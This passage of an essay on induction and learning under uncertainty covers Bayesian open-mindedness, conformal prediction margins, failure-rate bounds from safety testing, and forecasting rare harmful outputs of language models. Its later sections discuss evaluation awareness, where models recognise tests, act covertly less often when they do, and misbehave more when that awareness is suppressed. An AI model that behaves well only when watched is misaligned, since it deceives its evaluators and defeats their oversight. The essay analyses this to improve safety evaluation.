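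Belot's main example is a learner that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning it repeats one block of digits forever. Any finite string could be the start of a periodic sequence or of one that isn't. He calls a learner open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further data would put its probability for "periodic" at one half or more, and other data would put it below one half.

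An opponent who chooses the digits can make such a learner switch forever between favouring a fair coin and favouring a periodic sequence. Suppose the learner starts by giving the coin a probability of one half and divides the rest among the periodic sequences, one of which gets one in a million. After 20 digits that match this sequence, the coin's share of the original probability has shrunk to 0.5 × 2^(−20), or about one in two million, while the matching sequence still has its one in a million. The learner therefore gives a higher probability to the sequence being periodic. The opponent then departs from the pattern and keeps ruling out the most probable periodic sequences until the learner favours the coin. Next, the opponent follows some periodic sequence that fits all the digits so far until the learner switches back, and then repeats the cycle.

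Belot objects that a Bayesian learner must give probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails, even though that set is typical in the sense of his game. He doesn't blame Bayesians for the failure itself, since every open-minded method fails in the same way. He considers the reply that learners should not be open-minded about such questions. But someone watching Saturn's moon Hyperion tumble might reasonably think that its motion is probably chaotic and possibly periodic, and that no finite record could settle the matter.

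Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that Belot's notion of a typical sequence is a bad guide to what people should believe. In a typical sequence of coin tosses, in his sense, the share of heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, because a long enough run of heads or tails can always push it back toward either extreme. Anyone who gave probability zero to every untypical set of sequences would be certain that the share of heads will behave this way, and no evidence could change her mind. But if she treated the tosses as exchangeable, she would be certain that the share will settle.

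This is a strong objection to treating typical outcomes as probable. It leaves a narrower version of Belot's point standing, which is that a Bayesian learner's certainty of success comes from its prior and would be there whether or not the prior suited the world. Others limit or avoid the charge:

- Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, shows that for several natural classes of question, Bayesian learners succeed on typical sequences too. For all sufficiently complex classes, there are questions on which they don't.
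- Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that the charge has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, a rule about adding up the probabilities of infinitely many events. They are free to doubt that they will reach the truth.

Either way, the learner's confidence in itself is not evidence of its reliability. Its past errors might be.

### Turning past errors into a margin

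Conformal prediction uses a learner's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. Suppose the bakery's program now forecasts how many hours a loaf will keep, and the baker wants a range that is right 90 per cent of the time. In the version that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call split conformal prediction, she proceeds as follows:

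1. Train the program on one set of loaves.
2. Use it to forecast 99 other loaves, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and find the 90th smallest. Say it is 14 hours.
4. For each new loaf, report the program's forecast plus or minus 14 hours.

If the 99 loaves and the new one are exchangeable, the new loaf's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, from smallest to largest. It is no bigger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when it ranks 90th or lower, and the chance of that is at least 90 in 100. (Ties can only raise it.)

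With n past errors ranked from smallest to largest and a target of 90 per cent, the cut-off is the error at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With nine past loaves, that is the largest error. With eight, the rank is still nine but there is no ninth error, so the method can't put any limit on how long the loaf might keep.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the program, which could be a huge neural network or a bad guess, but a bad program gets a wide margin. The method also works for labels. A machine that reads printed characters can score how badly each possible character fits the image, then report every character whose score is within the cut-off. For a smudged mark it might report "O or 0", which gives the user more information than an abstention would.

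### An average over easy and hard cases

The 90 per cent is an average over all the loaves the baker might bake. Suppose 80 per cent of her loaves are white and the rest are rye, which is harder to forecast. A margin of 14 hours could reach 90 per cent by being right for every white loaf but only half of the rye (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) reports that experiments have confirmed such differences in coverage between easy and hard cases.

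She can fix this by setting separate margins for white and rye bread, each based on 99 loaves of that type. But she can't do the same for every property a loaf might have. If she records each loaf's exact weight, no two loaves will match, so she will have no past errors for a loaf of 812.46 grams. Unless she assumes that loaves of similar weight have similar errors, any finite margin could be too small for that weight. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes coverage for each individual case as unachievable without degenerate prediction sets, such as "any length of time".

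The 90 per cent guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of 99 loaves that could set the margin. An unlucky set may contain too few large errors, which makes the margin too narrow. If the loaves are independent draws from one source and there are no ties, the true share of new loaves within the margin will typically differ from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 past loaves, the typical difference would be 0.3 points.

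### Correcting the margin after a miss

In July, when bread goes mouldy sooner, the winter errors are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, and the guarantee lapses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose adjusting the margin after each outcome. The method starts by aiming for a miss rate *a* of 10 per cent, then updates it:

new *a* = old *a* + γ × (0.1 − miss),

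where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.005, the value they use in their experiments, each hit raises *a* by 0.0005, which tends to narrow the next range slightly, and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which tends to widen it.

They prove that over T rounds, the share of misses differs from 10 per cent by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT), which is 181/T here. The limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about the data. If *a* falls below zero, the range includes everything and can't miss, so *a* stops falling. If *a* rises above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so *a* stops rising. Since *a* can't go far below zero or above 1, the total rise from hits and the total fall from misses must nearly cancel.

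Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. With a fixed *a*, the ranges failed to cover fluctuations in shares of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed near 90 per cent, averaged over periods of about two years. They examined 12 stocks and report that the adaptive method did well on all of them. They show results for four, which they picked because the fixed method clearly failed on them.

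Like calibration, this guarantee can be met by a useless method. One that reported "anything is possible" on nine days and an empty range on the tenth would be right exactly 90 per cent of the time. The correction also comes only after the misses. If errors suddenly became larger than any on the baker's list, and she didn't add the new ones to it, the method would miss 23 times in a row before *a* fell below zero.

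*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found that in simulations, several adaptive forecasters had difficulty regaining their target coverage after an abrupt change. In one of the two simulated settings, these forecasters covered 91 to 96 per cent of outcomes over the whole run, but their ranges were from a third wider to more than twice as wide as those of the paper's own method. That method recovers sooner because it uses new data to revise its past forecasts, but it too can adjust only after the change appears in the data. Neither approach helps when the first error is fatal, as it was for Russell's chicken.

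### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Someone deciding whether an AI system is safe to release usually tests it first, and if the system is good, she may see no failures. Suppose each use has the same chance p of failing and she runs N independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. After 10,000 tests without a failure, she can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

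That is a good result for a spam filter. But if people use the system ten million times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one expected failure in ten million uses, she would need about 30 million clean tests. Laplace's rule gives a lower estimate, a 1/10,002 probability that the next use fails, but that still comes to about 1,000 failures in ten million uses.

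Both figures depend on the tests being independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, there are in effect only 100 tests. The upper bound is then 3 per cent.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. They estimate the probability that a request produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether one answer was harmful. Two requests that have produced no harmful answers in testing may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

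Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability p expected among n requests grows regularly with n, with −ln p falling roughly as a power of n. They estimate the exponent from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the trend to larger n.

For example, suppose the highest probability, p, is about 0.03 per cent among 100 requests and 1.8 per cent among 1,000. Then −ln p has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2 for 10,000 requests, where p is 14 per cent, and 1 for 100,000, where p is 37 per cent. A developer who had seen nothing above 2 per cent would have reason to expect that some request in a release of 100,000 will succeed more than a third of the time.

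Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information that another model had generated. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose an option such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 5 percentage points, but they warn that a model may behave differently outside such questions.

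They also found that the total risk can be high even when each request is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent.

This is an improvement on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful output, which is quick to compute but misses harmful outputs worded differently. More importantly, the method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they haven't studied cases where the sources differ, and that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

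Expecting test results to carry over to real use is a further induction, as Spelda and Stritecky argued. A tester can't support it by citing the exchangeability of test cases and real ones, because that is what she has to find out.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tested cases no longer represent the untested ones. More tests will then only make the tester more confident of the wrong answer, as with the badly mixed urn.

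Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, but otherwise fails once in a hundred uses. If it recognises every test, it will pass all 10,000 and then fail about 100,000 times in ten million uses. If it recognises 99 per cent of the tests, only the other 100 provide evidence about ordinary use. If none of those 100 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 3 per cent, but a tester who doesn't know that the model recognised the other 9,900 will report 0.03 per cent.

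"Behave safely" and "behave safely in situations that look like tests" may have earned the same rewards throughout training, as "get the coin" and "go to the right" did in CoinRun, so a model could learn the second rule without intending to deceive anyone. Unlike in CoinRun, testers can't separate the two rules just by inventing new situations, because any situation they invent is a test. They need a test that the model can't recognise as one.

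OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, since models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test than when they weren't. Results from tests the model recognises are therefore likely to be too favourable.

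Anthropic reported in the same month that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester. Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 and found no serious misconduct. But the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. That seems the right conclusion to draw from such a clean record.

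These percentages come from different tests and can't be compared directly. They also count only awareness that a model puts into words. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and behave as it would have anyway. The percentages therefore don't measure how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is in a test, which is what a tester needs to know.

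### Evidence from inside the system

One way to find out is to look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model treats a situation as a test, suppress the pattern, and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Behavioural tests alone could not have shown this, because they record only what the model does when the pattern is active.

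If a program is small enough, reading its code can replace testing it. Anyone who reads the bakery program's code and finds the rule "mouldy from day 5 onwards" can deduce its answer for a loaf of any age, including ages nobody has tested. This deduction assumes that the computer will keep running the code correctly, but not that the next answer will resemble the previous ones.

Nobody can yet read a large neural network in this way. Researchers find a pattern that goes with tests, or with deception, by comparing the network's activity on examples they have labelled. They then infer that the pattern means the same thing in new situations, which is another induction. The same examples might fit "this is a test" and "this text is written in an artificial style" equally well, and a detector trained on them could pick up either. When researchers suppress the pattern, they also assume that the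 altered model behaves as the original would in real use, although the alteration may have changed other things.

Internal readings are still worth having because they rely on a different assumption from test records. A clean test record is misleading if the model recognises tests, while a detector that has learned the wrong pattern can give a clean internal reading when there is a problem. If these two failures were independent and each had a one in ten chance, both would happen one time in a hundred. They may not be independent, though, since the same researchers often design the tests and choose the examples that train the detector.

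Understanding a learner completely would let us predict what it will do, but not whether its own predictions will be right. Someone who understood every nerve in the chicken's brain could have known that it would expect food on the 101st morning, but she would also have needed to know the farmer's plans to tell that it would be wrong.
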